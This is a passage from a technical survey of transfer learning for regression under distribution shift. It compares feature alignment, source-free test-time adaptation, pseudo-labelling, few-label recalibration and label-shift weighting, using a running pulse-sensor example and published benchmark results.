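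Kernel methods replace a feature vector z with a long list of functions of z, so that averages over the list capture the shape of a distribution as well as its mean. They do the same for y. Write C_ZY for the covariance between the two lists, and C_ZZ and C_YY for the covariances within each. The conditional mean operator is

U = C_ZY C_YY⁻¹

Given an output, U returns the average of the feature functions among examples with that output. It is a least-squares solution with the roles reversed, predicting features from outputs. The conditional covariance operator is

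R = C_ZZ − C_ZY C_YY⁻¹ C_YZ

which describes how much the features still vary once the output is known. (In practice, a small constant added to C_YY makes it possible to invert.) Training reduces the difference between the source's operators and the target's.

Both operators need target outputs, and since there are none, COD uses pseudo-labels. In the simplest version, where each list contains only the value itself, U and R are ordinary numbers for the pulse example:

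| Examples | Outputs used | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source users | True labels | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| User C | True labels | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| User C | Pseudo-labels | 0.5 | 0 |
| A new user just like the source users | Pseudo-labels | 0.5 | 0 |

With true labels, we could tell from either number that user C differs from the source. But the pseudo-labels follow the source's line, so with them user C gives the same numbers as a user whose relationship between reading and label has not changed. More complex kernels would not help, because the pseudo-labels are the same function of the reading for both users.

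The user in the last row matches the source exactly, but the numbers differ from those in the first row because pseudo-labels lack the noise of real outputs. COD would try to correct this difference even though no real shift exists. The missing noise matters little for photographs of shapes or heads, which determine the output almost completely. It could matter a lot for outputs that the inputs predict poorly, including many medical ones.

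Yang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of matching separately. Conditional matching alone did worse than marginal matching alone on the dSprites pictures of shapes, and only slightly better on the Biwi Kinect photographs of heads. A likely reason is that the pseudo-labels were inaccurate. In Nejjar and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on the coloured shapes had a total error of 0.90 on the Scream pictures, while always guessing the middle of each range would give about 0.82. Pseudo-labels this inaccurate are a poor guide to which features belong together. Marginal matching doesn't use them, so it can improve the predictions before conditional matching relies on them.

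Even perfect matching of P(Z|Y) leaves P(Y|Z) changed if there is a label shift.

### What the benchmarks measure

Research on these methods relies heavily on three image collections. dSprites has drawings in three styles, and each style contains 737,280 drawings, one for every combination of shape, size, orientation and position. The network predicts size and position. MPI3D shows objects on a robot arm as simple renderings, realistic renderings and real photographs, and the network predicts two angles of rotation. Biwi Kinect has over 15,000 photographs of 6 women and 14 men turning their heads, and the network transfers from one sex to the other.

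Nejjar and colleagues compared methods on all three, using only source labels. The table again gives sums of mean absolute errors, averaged over all directions of transfer.

| Method | dSprites | Biwi Kinect | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.498 | 0.335 | 0.377 |
| Adaptive Feature Norm | 0.523 | 0.365 | 0.390 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.283 |
| RSD | 0.237 | 0.280 | 0.205 |
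| DARE-GRAM | 0.164 | 0.260 | 0.160 |

Adaptive Feature Norm, a classification method that enlarges the features, was worse than no adaptation on every benchmark, as expected if regression is sensitive to feature size. Domain-adversarial training helped a lot with drawings and robot arms but did not help with heads. DARE-GRAM had the lowest average error on every benchmark, although its lead over RSD on Biwi Kinect was small.

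These improvements are real, but they come from a narrow kind of problem, in which the scene looks different to the network while the rule that links the scene to its label stays the same. A square in the top left corner has the same position whether the background is plain or noisy, and a head turned by 30° has the same angle whoever it belongs to.

This matches user D in the pulse example, who performs the same exertions as the source users but is measured with a different instrument. Each dSprites style includes every combination, so the distribution of outputs is exactly the same in every style and the lower bound on the error from matching is zero. No transfer in dSprites resembles user A or user B, so a method that would do badly on them is not penalized on this benchmark. A method's low errors on dSprites are good evidence that it can undo a change of appearance, but almost no evidence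 about how it handles a changed P(Y|X).

Ratings by people would be a harder test. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) applies RSD, DARE-GRAM and several classification methods to predicting how much a particular person will like an image, using training ratings from a different visual domain. A person may judge images differently in the two domains, so a network could identify everything in an image correctly and still predict the wrong rating.

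### Adapting without the source data

RSD, DARE-GRAM and COD all need the source examples during adaptation, but a hospital may be unable to share them and a watch may not have room to store them. Source-free methods use only the trained model and unlabelled target inputs. Test-time adaptation also works without the source examples, and it updates the model on small batches of new inputs while the model is making predictions.

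In *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) store a short summary of the source features before deploying the model. For each target batch, they adjust the network so that its features fit this summary, but keep the last layer fixed.

The mean and variance of each feature are a poor summary to align, because most features in a trained regression network hardly vary. In a network that read house numbers from photographs, only 353 of 2,048 features varied at all, and these were so strongly correlated that they spanned just 14 dimensions. The measure of mismatch divides by the variances, so features that hardly vary can make it extremely large.

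The authors' method, significant-subspace alignment (SSA), finds the directions in which the source features vary most, usually 100 of them. Suppose that the source features have mean 0 and variance λ along one such direction, and the target batch has mean m and variance s². The penalty for that direction is

½ [(m² + λ)/s² + (m² + s²)/λ − 2]

which is zero only if m = 0 and s² = λ. Directions that have more influence on the prediction get more weight. To lower the penalty, SSA changes only the scale and offset parameters in the network's normalisation layers.

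Adachi and colleagues report R², the share of the outputs' variance that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse.

| Task | No adaptation | Matching every feature | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit values: house numbers → handwriting | 0.406 | Diverged | 0.511 |
| Age: clear → corrupted face images | −0.678 | 0.705 | 0.731 |
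| Head angles: one sex → the other | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| House prices: inland → coastal California | 0.605 | Diverged | 0.639 |

The gain is very large for the corrupted faces, where noise and blur had made the original predictions useless. Blurring a photograph does not change the person's age, so this is again a change of appearance.

House prices are the most interesting case for conditional shift, since two houses with the same recorded features could easily differ in price if one is near the sea. SSA raised R² by only 0.034, and three other methods lowered it to 0.510, 0.318 and −0.726. A network trained with target labels reached 0.729. The experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of shift, so either could explain the remaining gap to that network.

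The paper explicitly assumes covariate shift and leaves changes in the relationship between input and output to future work. Alignment can still do harm when that assumption holds. With the reading as the only feature, SSA would subtract 3 from user A's readings, the same harmful correction as before.

Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression*, extend SSA. Their method also compares variances along combinations of the main directions, and can add a penalty, with weight λ, for features that stray outside those directions. They prove, for normally distributed features, that

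|average target prediction − average source prediction| ≤ √(2D) × (standard deviation of source predictions)

where D measures the mismatch between the source and target features. Lowering D therefore keeps the average prediction close to its value in the source.

Nguyen and colleagues present this as a guarantee of robustness, and it is one if the average output has stayed the same. For user A, the predictions should average 17, compared with 11 for the source. Before any adaptation, D is 9, so the bound is 8.5, and the difference of 6 between the two averages is within it. Once the features match, D is zero, and the theorem forces the average prediction to be 11, which is 6 too low.

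In experiments, the new method raised R² from SSA's 0.452 to 0.473 on handwritten digits and from 0.583 to 0.619 on corrupted faces. It performed better with λ = 0 on the digits and with λ = 1 on the faces. Without target labels, a user cannot directly check which setting suits a new problem.

In one experiment in *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for networks that imitate physical simulations, DARE-GRAM's target error depended on how the researchers chose its settings. The error was 0.266 when they used target labels to choose, and 0.276 and 0.364 with two selection rules that need no target labels. Under the second rule, the error varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.107.

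### Pseudo-labels from a guess at the outputs

*Target-agnostic Source-free Domain Adaptation for Regression Tasks* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the predictions instead of aligning features. Its method, TASFAR, assumes that outputs from the same setting resemble each other. For example, if most of an elderly person's steps are between 0.5 and 0.8 metres long, the next one probably is too.

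TASFAR runs the network twenty times on each target input, switching off a random fifth of its units each time, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the predictions. It classifies a prediction as confident if its uncertainty is below the 90th percentile for source predictions. From the confident predictions, it estimates the distribution of the target's outputs. For each uncertain input, it multiplies this distribution by a normal curve centered on the network's prediction and uses the mean of the result as a pseudo-label. It then retrains the network on the pseudo-labels.

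Suppose the confident predictions suggest step lengths with a mean of 0.65 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If an uncertain prediction is 0.95 metres, also with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, its pseudo-label is 0.80 metres, halfway between 0.65 and 0.95.

He et al. tested TASFAR on four tasks: tracking pedestrians from phone sensors, counting people in images, predicting house prices, and predicting taxi trip times. Its error was 14%, 24%, 22% and 28% lower, respectively, than that of earlier source-free methods. It did about as well as methods that had access to the source data.

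The paper assumes that P(X|Y) is the same in source and target, so it allows P(Y|X) to change, but only as far as a new distribution of outputs would change it. This is the label shift assumption. Under it, the correct update is

P_T(y|x) ∝ P_S(y|x) × P_T(y) / P_S(y)

and TASFAR leaves out the division by P_S(y). Consider a new user who is just like the source users in the pulse example, with a reading of 7. The source model correctly predicts 15, with a noise variance of 1. Exertion has mean 11 and variance 5, so multiplying by its distribution gives a pseudo-label of 14.3, although nothing has changed. The multiplication makes sense if an uncertain prediction is more like a blurred measurement of the true value, which may be a fair description of a network faced with an unfamiliar image. It would explain why the method works as well as it does.

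This kind of uncertainty depends only on the inputs. User B's readings resemble the training data, so the network's uncertainty is low and TASFAR uses its predictions unchanged, even though they are 3 too low. For A and D, the readings that resemble the training data are the low ones. If uncertainty is low only for those readings, TASFAR will estimate that exertion is generally low and reduce the other predictions, making them more accurate for D but less accurate for A.

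Biswas, Dukkipati and Sridharan (2025), in *Semi-supervised Deep Transfer for Regression without Domain Alignment*, include a division that addresses the missing term. Their method, CRAFT, picks the pseudo-label y that maximises

(normal curve around the prediction, at y) × P(y) / (sum of the curves for all target inputs, at y)

where P(y) is the expected distribution of the target's outputs. For a user just like the source users, P(y) and the sum cancel if the curves have the right width, and the pseudo-label equals the prediction. For user B, whose exertion averages 14, they don't cancel, and each pseudo-label is 0.6 above the prediction in the first round. Retraining then moves the predictions in the right direction.

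This can correct a changed relationship because P(y) adds information about the target's outputs. If P(y) is wrong, it can just as easily move the predictions in the wrong direction. CRAFT also trains on a small number of labelled target examples. In tests predicting gaze direction from brain recordings and age from brain scans, it reduced the root mean squared error by up to 9% compared with ordinary retraining on those labels, and by more than 3% compared with four other source-free methods, including TASFAR.

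### Alignment when there are already some labels

A few target labels can remove much of the benefit of alignment. Sim and Kim trained networks with all the source labels and 5% of the target labels, and gave every alignment method the same labels. For Biwi Kinect, 5% meant 50 photographs of men or 35 of women.

| Mean absolute error | Biwi Kinect | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|
| Source and 5% of target labels, no alignment | 6.00 | 5.09 |
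| Domain-adversarial training | 5.83 | 4.97 |
| RSD | 5.73 | 4.78 |
| DARE-GRAM | 5.93 | 3.78 |
| WhiteCon | 4.71 | 2.04 |
| All target labels | 2.96 | 1.27 |

On Biwi Kinect, the older alignment methods improved on plain training by less than 5%. In Nejjar and colleagues' comparison, RSD and DARE-GRAM had reduced the error by 16% and 22% without target labels. The two studies used different networks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. DARE-GRAM still helped considerably on MPI3D, where the images differ more between domains.

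Sim and Kim's own method, WhiteCon, aligns the source and target features by rescaling and rotating each set separately until its features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This resembles standardising each user's pulse readings, so it treats any difference in the average or spread of the features as a difference in appearance. In addition to alignment, WhiteCon makes a slightly distorted and a strongly distorted copy of each unlabelled target image, and trains the network to give the same answer for both. It also keeps the variances of the features similar under the two distortions.

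Most of the gain on Biwi Kinect seems to come from the consistency training, since the error without the feature transformation was 4.83, still far below that of the older methods. Consistency training requires only that the distortions not change the true output, which is why Sim and Kim avoided flipping the images. It does not require the target features to resemble the source features. But it cannot detect a change in the relationship between images and outputs, because a network whose predictions are 3 too low on both versions of an image is still consistent.

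The experiment also used more labels than this count includes. Sim and Kim chose the weights of the consistency penalties using a separate labelled validation set from the target, which held 100 photographs of men or 70 of women, twice as many labels as the networks trained on.

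## Correcting the relationship with a few labels from the new setting

Labelled target examples give direct evidence about P(Y|X) in the target, and a handful can be enough to correct a large error. The number needed depends on how flexible the correction is. Adding a constant to every prediction takes the fewest labels, and adjusting the slope as well takes a few more. Recalibration usually means one of these two corrections, which adjust the source model's output without changing the model itself. Modelling the residuals as a smooth function of the inputs takes more labels, fine-tuning part of a network takes more still, and training a new model on the target labels alone takes the most.

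### Offset and slope

To correct the offset, the analyst averages the residuals of n randomly chosen target examples and adds the result to every prediction. Let b be the true mean residual in the target and s² the variance of the residuals around it. Without the correction, the mean squared error is s² + b². With it, the error is s² + s²/n on average, because the estimated offset has a variance of s²/n. The correction therefore pays if

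b² > s²/n

For user B, b is 3 and s² is 1, so an offset correction lowers the error from 10 to 1 + 1/n, or 1.2 with five labels. For user C, the errors cancel on average, so b is 0. Since s² is 2, the same correction raises C's error from 2 to 2 + 2/n, or 2.4 with five labels.

C needs a new slope. If the analyst fits a straight line to n target labels by least squares, and the readings follow a normal distribution, the expected error is

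(1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − 3)

times the noise variance, which is 1 here. This comes to 1.8 with five labels and 1.26 with ten, whatever the true line. With three labels the expected error is infinite, because three readings can fall so close together that the fitted slope is wildly wrong.

The table compares the options for five labels. The last column uses a penalty on the change in slope, explained below.

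| User | No correction | Offset | Offset and slope | Offset and shrunken slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| C | 2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| D | 37 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

User A's relationship has not changed, so every correction makes A's predictions worse.

The analyst doesn't know b, only the mean of n residuals. The square of that mean exceeds b² by s²/n on average, so a sensible rule is to correct the offset only if the squared mean is more than about 2s²/n. Suppose B's five residuals are 3.5, 2.1, 4.2, 2.6 and 3.1. Their mean is 3.1 and their variance is 0.66, so the squared mean is 9.6, far above the threshold of 0.26, and the offset is corrected. If C's residuals are −1.5, 0.8, 1.9, −0.6 and 0.4, the squared mean is 0.04, below the threshold of 0.68, and the offset is left unchanged.

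### Correcting only part of the way

An all-or-nothing rule is crude when b² is close to s²/n. The alternative is shrinkage, which means adding only a fraction k of the mean residual. The expected error is then s² + (1 − k)²b² + k²s²/n, and the best fraction is

k = b² / (b² + s²/n)

With this k, the correction never increases the error on average. Computing k requires b², but an analyst who has recalibrated the model for earlier users can substitute the variance of their offsets, provided those offsets average zero. Suppose this variance is 0.2, the residual variance is 1 and each new user supplies five labels. Leaving the predictions alone or applying the full correction then adds 0.2 to the error on average, while applying half the correction adds 0.1.

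Shrinkage works well for typical users but poorly for unusual ones. B's offset of 3 is far larger than a variance of 0.2 would suggest, and applying only half the correction would leave B with an error of 3.3 instead of 1.2.

The slope can be shrunk too, by minimising the sum of squared residuals plus a multiple of the squared change in slope. The last column of the table uses a multiple of 1. This penalty gives the lowest error for C of any method in the table, and its error for B is only 0.2 higher than with the offset alone. It is a reasonable default for someone who has five labels and doesn't know which kind of change to expect.

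Lei and colleagues extend the idea to a whole set of regression coefficients. They fit one regression to the source labels and another to the target labels, then combine the two estimates using an upper limit on how far the coefficients may have changed. Under some conditions on the inputs, the worst-case error of the combined estimate is at most 27 times the lowest that any method could achieve. This bound is loose, but the method did well in simulations with 50 inputs, 2,000 source labels and 500 target labels. The combined estimate was better than ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) on either dataset alone, at every size of change they tried. The advantage was greatest when the change was about a fifth as large as the coefficients, because the source estimate is nearly right on its own when the change is much smaller and adds little when it is much larger.

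### Corrections that vary with the input

An offset and a slope cannot describe every change. A sensor might be accurate at rest and read too low during hard exercise. A more flexible correction treats the residual as a smooth function of x and estimates it with a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby inputs have similar residuals. The analyst sets the model's assumptions about how large the residuals tend to be and over what distance they stay similar.

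Suppose the analyst expects corrections with a variance of 9 that stay similar over a distance of about 1, and has one label, at a reading of 5, with a residual of 3. The estimated correction at x is then

3 × 9/(9 + 1) × exp(−(x − 5)²/2)

which is 2.7 at a reading of 5, 1.6 at 6 and 0.03 at 8. Far from any label, the predictions return to those of the source model. That is cautious, but for user B it is wrong, since B's exertion is 3 higher at every reading. If the analyst assumes a distance of 3 instead, the correction at 8 is 1.6. A constant offset is the extreme case in which the distance is infinite.

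Wang, Huang and Schneider (2014), in *Active Transfer Learning under Model Shift*, let all the marginal and conditional distributions change and assume only that the changes are smooth. One of their two methods adapts kernel mean matching to match P(Y|X) instead of the input distribution, and the other uses a Gaussian process to model both tasks and the difference between them. Smoothness is a much weaker assumption than a constant offset, but it can fail. If exertion in the new setting is 3 higher only among people over 60, a label from a 62-year-old will wrongly raise the predictions for 58-year-olds.

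Sometimes it is simpler to correct the inputs as well as the outputs. *Flexible Transfer Learning under Support and Model Shift* (Wang and Schneider, 2014) uses a few target labels to shift and rescale both X and Y. Correcting the inputs has no advantage in the pulse example, because lowering D's readings by 3 has the same effect on a straight line as lowering the predictions by 6. But if the source relationship is the curve y = x² and the new sensor reads 3 too high, the true relationship in the target is y = (x − 3)². The source model's predictions are then 21 too high at a reading of 5 and 39 too high at 8, so subtracting a constant from them can't correct the error, but subtracting 3 from the readings does.

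Another option is to multiply the source prediction by a factor that varies with x. For user C, the right factor is 0.71 at a reading of 3, 1 at 5 and 1.13 at 7. According to *Local transfer learning Gaussian process modeling* (2024), a paper on fast statistical substitutes for slow computer simulations, such a factor can be too flexible when target data are scarce, especially if the source is informative only for some inputs. The fit then follows the noise in the few labels.

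### Models with many inputs

Recalibration estimates only an offset and a slope, however many inputs the model has, while retraining a linear model with p inputs estimates p + 1 coefficients. If the inputs are normally distributed, a model retrained on n labels has an expected error of (1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − p − 2) times the noise variance. With ten inputs, that is 2.36 times the noise variance for 20 labels and 1.29 times for 50. Recalibrating with 20 labels gives 1.11 times if only the offset and slope have changed.

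If individual coefficients have changed, recalibration corrects only part of the error. Suppose the source relationship is x₁ + x₂, the target relationship is 2x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. The mean squared difference between the two relationships is 1. The best recalibration multiplies the source prediction by 1.5, which reduces the difference to 0.5 but makes the coefficient of x₁ too small and that of x₂ too large.

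Methods between recalibration and retraining assume that the source and target coefficients differ only a little, or only in a few places. For example, a hospital model might use 500 inputs, of which the new hospital measures three with different equipment. The lasso, a form of least squares, is well suited to finding such differences because it penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

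Trans-Lasso (2022) fits a lasso to the pooled source and target examples. It then fits a second lasso to the residuals of the target examples and adds the two sets of coefficients. The second fit estimates only the difference between the pooled and target coefficients, which takes fewer target labels than estimating 500 coefficients from scratch.

He, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *TransFusion* that pooling causes errors in the estimated relationship when the sources have different input distributions. Suppose two equally large sources have slopes of 3 and 1, and the target has a slope of 2. If the inputs have mean zero and the same variance in both sources, the pooled slope is 2. If the variance is instead 4 in the source with slope 3 and 1 in the other, the pooled slope is (4 × 3 + 1 × 1)/5 = 2.6, so the marginal shift between the sources has caused an error of 0.6.

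TransFusion gives every source its own coefficients, penalizes their absolute differences from the target's, and then averages the coefficients, weighted by sample size. In the example, the average of 3 and 1 is 2 whatever the variances. A second step uses the target labels to correct the average, as in Trans-Lasso. This step helps if the sources all differ from the target in the same direction, but with too few target labels it can make the estimate worse. He et al. therefore suggest computing the estimate with and without the second step and keeping the one with the smaller validation error.

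The simulations used 500 inputs, 10 of which affected the output in the target, with 150 target examples and up to nine sources of 200 examples each. When the inputs had the same distribution in the target and every source, TransFusion and Trans-Lasso were about equally accurate. When the correlations between inputs differed from source to source, TransFusion's accuracy hardly changed, but Trans-Lasso's coefficients became much less accurate. With only a few sources, they were worse than those of a lasso fitted to the target alone. In another version of TransFusion, for sources that cannot share their data, such as separate hospitals, each source sends the target a single set of estimated coefficients.

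### Keeping the source examples that fit

TrAdaBoost.R2, which Pardoe and Stone introduced in 2010, assumes that some source examples follow the target's relationship and others do not. It fits a series of models to all the source and target examples. After each fit, it lowers the weight of badly predicted source examples and raises the weight of badly predicted target examples. Over many rounds, source examples that conflict with the target labels lose their influence.

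Importance weighting uses only the inputs, whereas this boosting procedure also uses the outputs. The difference matters for a mixed source, such as the one in which 10% of the examples came from sensors reading 3 too high. Importance weighting gave those examples more weight for both A and D, which made predictions for A worse. Boosting would give more weight to the examples from accurate sensors if it had labels from A, and to those from faulty sensors if it had labels from D.

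Boosting helps user B less if nobody in the source takes the drug. Only about one source example in 740 then lies 3 or more above the source line, and only because of noise. Boosting can select these examples, but they contain no information about the drug, and an offset estimated from five labels would do better.

### Fine-tuning a network

Fine-tuning continues training a source network on target labels, usually briefly and in small steps. Because the parameters start at their source values and don't move far, fine-tuning has much the same effect as shrinkage. The analyst can also train only the last layer or a small set of added parameters.

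Some of the best evidence on very small label counts comes from classification. Zeng and colleagues transferred models between US states on three census tasks, with 2,550 pairs of states per task. They wrote each person's record as text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. When the task was to predict who has public health insurance, fine-tuning on 32 labels from the target state raised macro-F1 by 1.2 points on average. The gain was larger, at 5.4 points, in the 500 pairs of states where P(Y|X) changed most.

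Each experiment used another 32 target labels to choose settings such as the learning rate, for a total of 64. Zeng and colleagues also tried using all 64 to choose settings, with no fine-tuning. This was clearly worse than fine-tuning in two of the three tasks and only slightly worse in the third, predicting income. Updating every parameter gave similar results to updating a small added set.

Biswas and colleagues tested whether unlabelled target examples improve regression predictions when some target labels are available. They used CRAFT, which combines the labels with adjusted pseudo-labels, to predict the size of eye movements from electrical recordings of the brain. The model moved from a task in which people searched for a symbol to one in which they looked at dots, with about 120 labelled examples from the new task. They also predicted age from brain scans, moving from 14,503 British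 participants to 188 Indian ones, with labels for about 30 of the Indian participants.

| Root mean squared error | Eye movements (pixels) | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the mean | 149.1 | 7.91 |
| Fine-tuning on the labels | 92.3 | 7.41 |
| Progressive Mixup | 135.7 | 7.71 |
| BBCN | 99.8 | 8.00 |
| TASFAR | 86.4 | 7.47 |
| DataFree | 87.6 | 7.36 |
| CRAFT | 84.2 | 7.14 |
| Fine-tuning on all target labels | 51.5 | 6.14 |

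In both tasks, CRAFT closed about a fifth of the gap between fine-tuning on a few labels and fine-tuning on all the labels. It was run only three times, and its lead over TASFAR on eye movements was smaller than the variation between those runs. Progressive Mixup and BBCN, two methods designed for classification, did worse than plain fine-tuning in both tasks, although they had the same labels plus the unlabelled examples. For age, even CRAFT was not much better than guessing the average.

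In another test, Biswas and colleagues removed 80% of the people above the average age from the target training data. Fine-tuning then had an error of 8.40 years, no better than always predicting the mean, while CRAFT's error was 7.98 years. But they had given CRAFT the true age distribution, which an analyst with a biased sample would have to get from another source.

### Combining several sources

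If there are several source models, the analyst can recalibrate by regressing the target labels on all their predictions at once, with one slope per source. *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching* (Zhang, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues, 2026) extends this from the average output to the whole distribution of outputs at each input.

For each source, they train a network that takes an input and some random noise and generates a possible output. At every labelled target input, they generate 3,000 outputs from each source network and combine them as β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ and so on, with the same coefficients at every input. They choose the coefficients that minimise the continuous ranked probability score, averaged over the target labels. For a label y and two independent draws Z and Z′ from the combined outputs, the score is

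average of |y − Z| − ½ × average of |Z − Z′|

The term |y − Z| makes the score lower when outputs are close to the label. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws stops the outputs from collapsing to a single value, and the true distribution gets the lowest score on average. With the coefficients fixed, the method uses the combination to give every source input a new pseudo-label. It then trains an ordinary regression model on these examples and the labelled target examples, using importance weights if the inputs have shifted.

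The method assumes that some fixed combination of the sources reproduces the target's distribution at every input. User B satisfies this assumption exactly, with β₀ = 3 and β₁ = 1. User C nearly satisfies it, but multiplying the source outputs by 1.5 and subtracting 5.5 to get the right line also makes the noise 1.5 times as large. The best-scoring compromise has a slope of 2.90 instead of 3, which adds only 0.01 to C's mean squared error.

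Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with two sources and a target. The target's mean was a third of one source's mean minus a constant, so the assumption about the mean held. The noise variance was 0.25. With 30 times as many examples in each source as in the target, a neural network had an error of 0.375 when trained on the target alone, 2.498 when trained on pooled source and target data without correction, and 0.301 with the new method. For XGBoost, which uses decision trees, the new method reduced the error only slightly, from 0.307 with the target alone to 0.302.

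Matching only the average output at each input gave almost identical errors, at 0.302 for both the network and XGBoost. Matching the whole distribution did make the generated outputs resemble real ones much more closely. Ordinary regression on the source predictions is therefore probably enough for point predictions, but needing the spread of the outputs as well is a reason to match quantiles.

The main real application was predicting how many people use an app each month in a given country. Each of five apps had about 200 observations. Four served as sources, and the fifth had known figures for only some countries. The table gives mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

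| Method | Platform I | Platform II |
|---|---|---|
| Target only, XGBoost | 9.18 | 9.00 |
| Target only, neural network | 5.72 | 5.01 |
| Target only, kernel ridge regression | 21.79 | 32.22 |
| Quantile matching, same three models | 4.07 to 4.21 | 3.77 to 3.84 |
| Kernel ridge regression with source selection | 6.98 | 4.97 |
| CDAR | 139.33 | 117.15 |

Quantile matching reduced the error by about a quarter or more compared with the best model trained on the target alone, and it made the choice of model almost irrelevant. But an error of 4.07 on this scale means a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 7.5, so the figures for individual countries are still very rough.

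CDAR, from *Deep transfer learning for conditional shift in regression* (Xu Liu and three co-authors, 2021), trains a network to match the conditional distributions in source and target, representing them by operators similar to those in COD. With real target labels, such operators can reveal a change like user C's, which pseudo-labels hide. Here, CDAR did many times worse than ignoring the sources. However, Zhang and colleagues had replaced its convolutional network with a simpler one, otherwise keeping the original settings, and had only about 200 examples per app. The comparison is a good reason not to use CDAR on small tables, but it is weak evidence about larger problems of the kind CDAR was designed for.

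The benefit of quantile matching depended on the number of labels when the sources were apartment rents in Illinois, Ohio and Washington and the target was rents in Florida. It reduced XGBoost's error by 12% with 100 Florida labels and by 1.7% with 300, but increased it by 2.7% with 500. It reduced the neural network's error by 80% with 100 labels and by 34% with 500. Each percentage is relative to the same type of model without quantile matching, and a network trained on 100 examples is easy to improve on.

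### Which inputs to label

The best examples to label depend on the correction. Any inputs work equally well for a constant offset, but labels for a slope are most useful when they are far apart. With four labels at random readings, user C's expected error after refitting the line is 2.5, which is worse than no correction. The error falls to 1.5 with two labels at a reading of 4 and two at 6, and to 1.3 with two at 3 and two at 7. However, labels at only two readings are not enough to check whether the relationship is a straight line, so it is wise to put at least one in the middle.

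Choosing which examples to label based on their inputs does not distort the estimate of P(Y|X), as long as the correction has the right form. If the form is wrong, this choice can make predictions much worse. Suppose the analyst labels only readings of 7 for user C and then adjusts only the offset. The mean residual at 7 is 2, and adding 2 to every prediction raises C's error from 2 to about 6. Labels chosen by input also give a biased estimate of the average error, so estimating it still requires a random sample.

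A Gaussian process helps the analyst choose which examples to label because it estimates the uncertainty of its prediction at every input. The analyst can label the example that would reduce the uncertainty most, update the model and repeat. The most useful examples depend on the purpose. *Active Transfer Learning under Model Shift* illustrates this with the task of estimating the yield of vines from images of the grapes. A farmer who wants to sell the right amount of the crop in advance needs only the total yield, not the yield of each vine. The paper therefore treats choosing labels for a total, which it calls "active surveying", separately from active learning.

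The predictions for user C are wrong at almost every reading but right on average, so they need no correction if the goal is only to estimate C's total exertion over a month.

If some target labels already exist, the analyst can also look for inputs where the source and target models disagree. The WhyShift case study used this method to choose its 250 additional labels.

### Checking for negative transfer

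An analyst who has target labels can forgo transfer methods and either keep the source model unchanged or train on the target labels alone. A transfer method can do better than one of these simple alternatives and worse than the other. An offset correction for user C is worse than the unchanged model, and CDAR was worse than training on the target labels alone. The analyst should therefore compare the transfer method with both alternatives on target labels that none of the three used for fitting.

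Two simulations by Zhang and colleagues show why this check requires labels. In the first, the output rose with an input in the target but fell with it in one source, so Y had the same overall distribution in both even though the relationship was reversed. Quantile matching found the coefficient of −1 that undoes the reversal, and predictions improved over training on the target alone. In the second, the two source means were sin(z) and cos(z), and the target mean was sin(2z), where z was a weighted sum of the inputs. No fixed weighted sum of the two sources gives sin(2z), so the pseudo-labels were systematically wrong, and the final model often did worse than one trained on the target alone. The overall output distributions were again similar, and the problem was visible only in the outputs at given inputs.

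A few held-out labels are enough to confirm a large change in error, such as an offset correction that reduces B's error from 10 to about 1.2. Small changes are harder to detect. Suppose C's estimated offset is wrong by 0.63, which is typical with five labels, so that the correction raises the error from 2 to 2.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level, the analyst would need about 160 held-out labels, even when comparing both predictions on the same examples. An analyst with that many labels would do better to use them to refit the line.

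With very few labels, leave-one-out cross-validation makes better use of them. The analyst sets one label aside, estimates the correction from the others, predicts the label set aside, and repeats this for each label. For an offset, comparing this error with the unchanged model's error favors the offset when the squared mean residual exceeds about 2s²/n, nearly the same threshold as before. The comparison becomes less reliable as the number of candidate corrections grows. With ten labels and twenty candidates, for example, one candidate will probably look good by chance.

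## Correcting the relationship without labels, and the assumptions this takes

An analyst with no target labels can still correct for a changed relationship between X and Y, but must assume something about how it changed. The covariate shift assumption is that it did not change. Other assumptions allow a change but restrict its form, for example by holding P(X|Y) fixed or by supposing that the target resembles settings the analyst has already seen. The unlabelled inputs may then be enough to work out the correction, but they can seldom show that the assumption is true.

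### If only the distribution of outputs changes

The label shift assumption suits problems in which the output causes the inputs. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a disease that causes the same symptoms in every hospital but is more common in some. *ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a score for organ failure. Large hospitals receive the sickest patients, so scores are higher there, but patients with a given score have the same distribution of measurements at every hospital.

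Under this assumption, the analyst weights each source example according to its output,

ω(y) = p_T(y) / p_S(y)

and refits the model. The weighted source data then have the target's distribution, including its P(Y|X). If the analyst knows ω, weighted kernel regression can learn as fast as theory allows, as *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* proves. Without target labels, the analyst has to infer ω from the inputs, using the equation

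p_T(x) / p_S(x) = ∫ ω(y) p_S(y|x) dy

The left side is the density ratio from ordinary importance weighting, which can be estimated without labels, and the source data determine p_S(y|x). With three classes, the integral is a sum with three unknown weights, whereas with a continuous output the unknown is a curve that gives a weight for every value of y.

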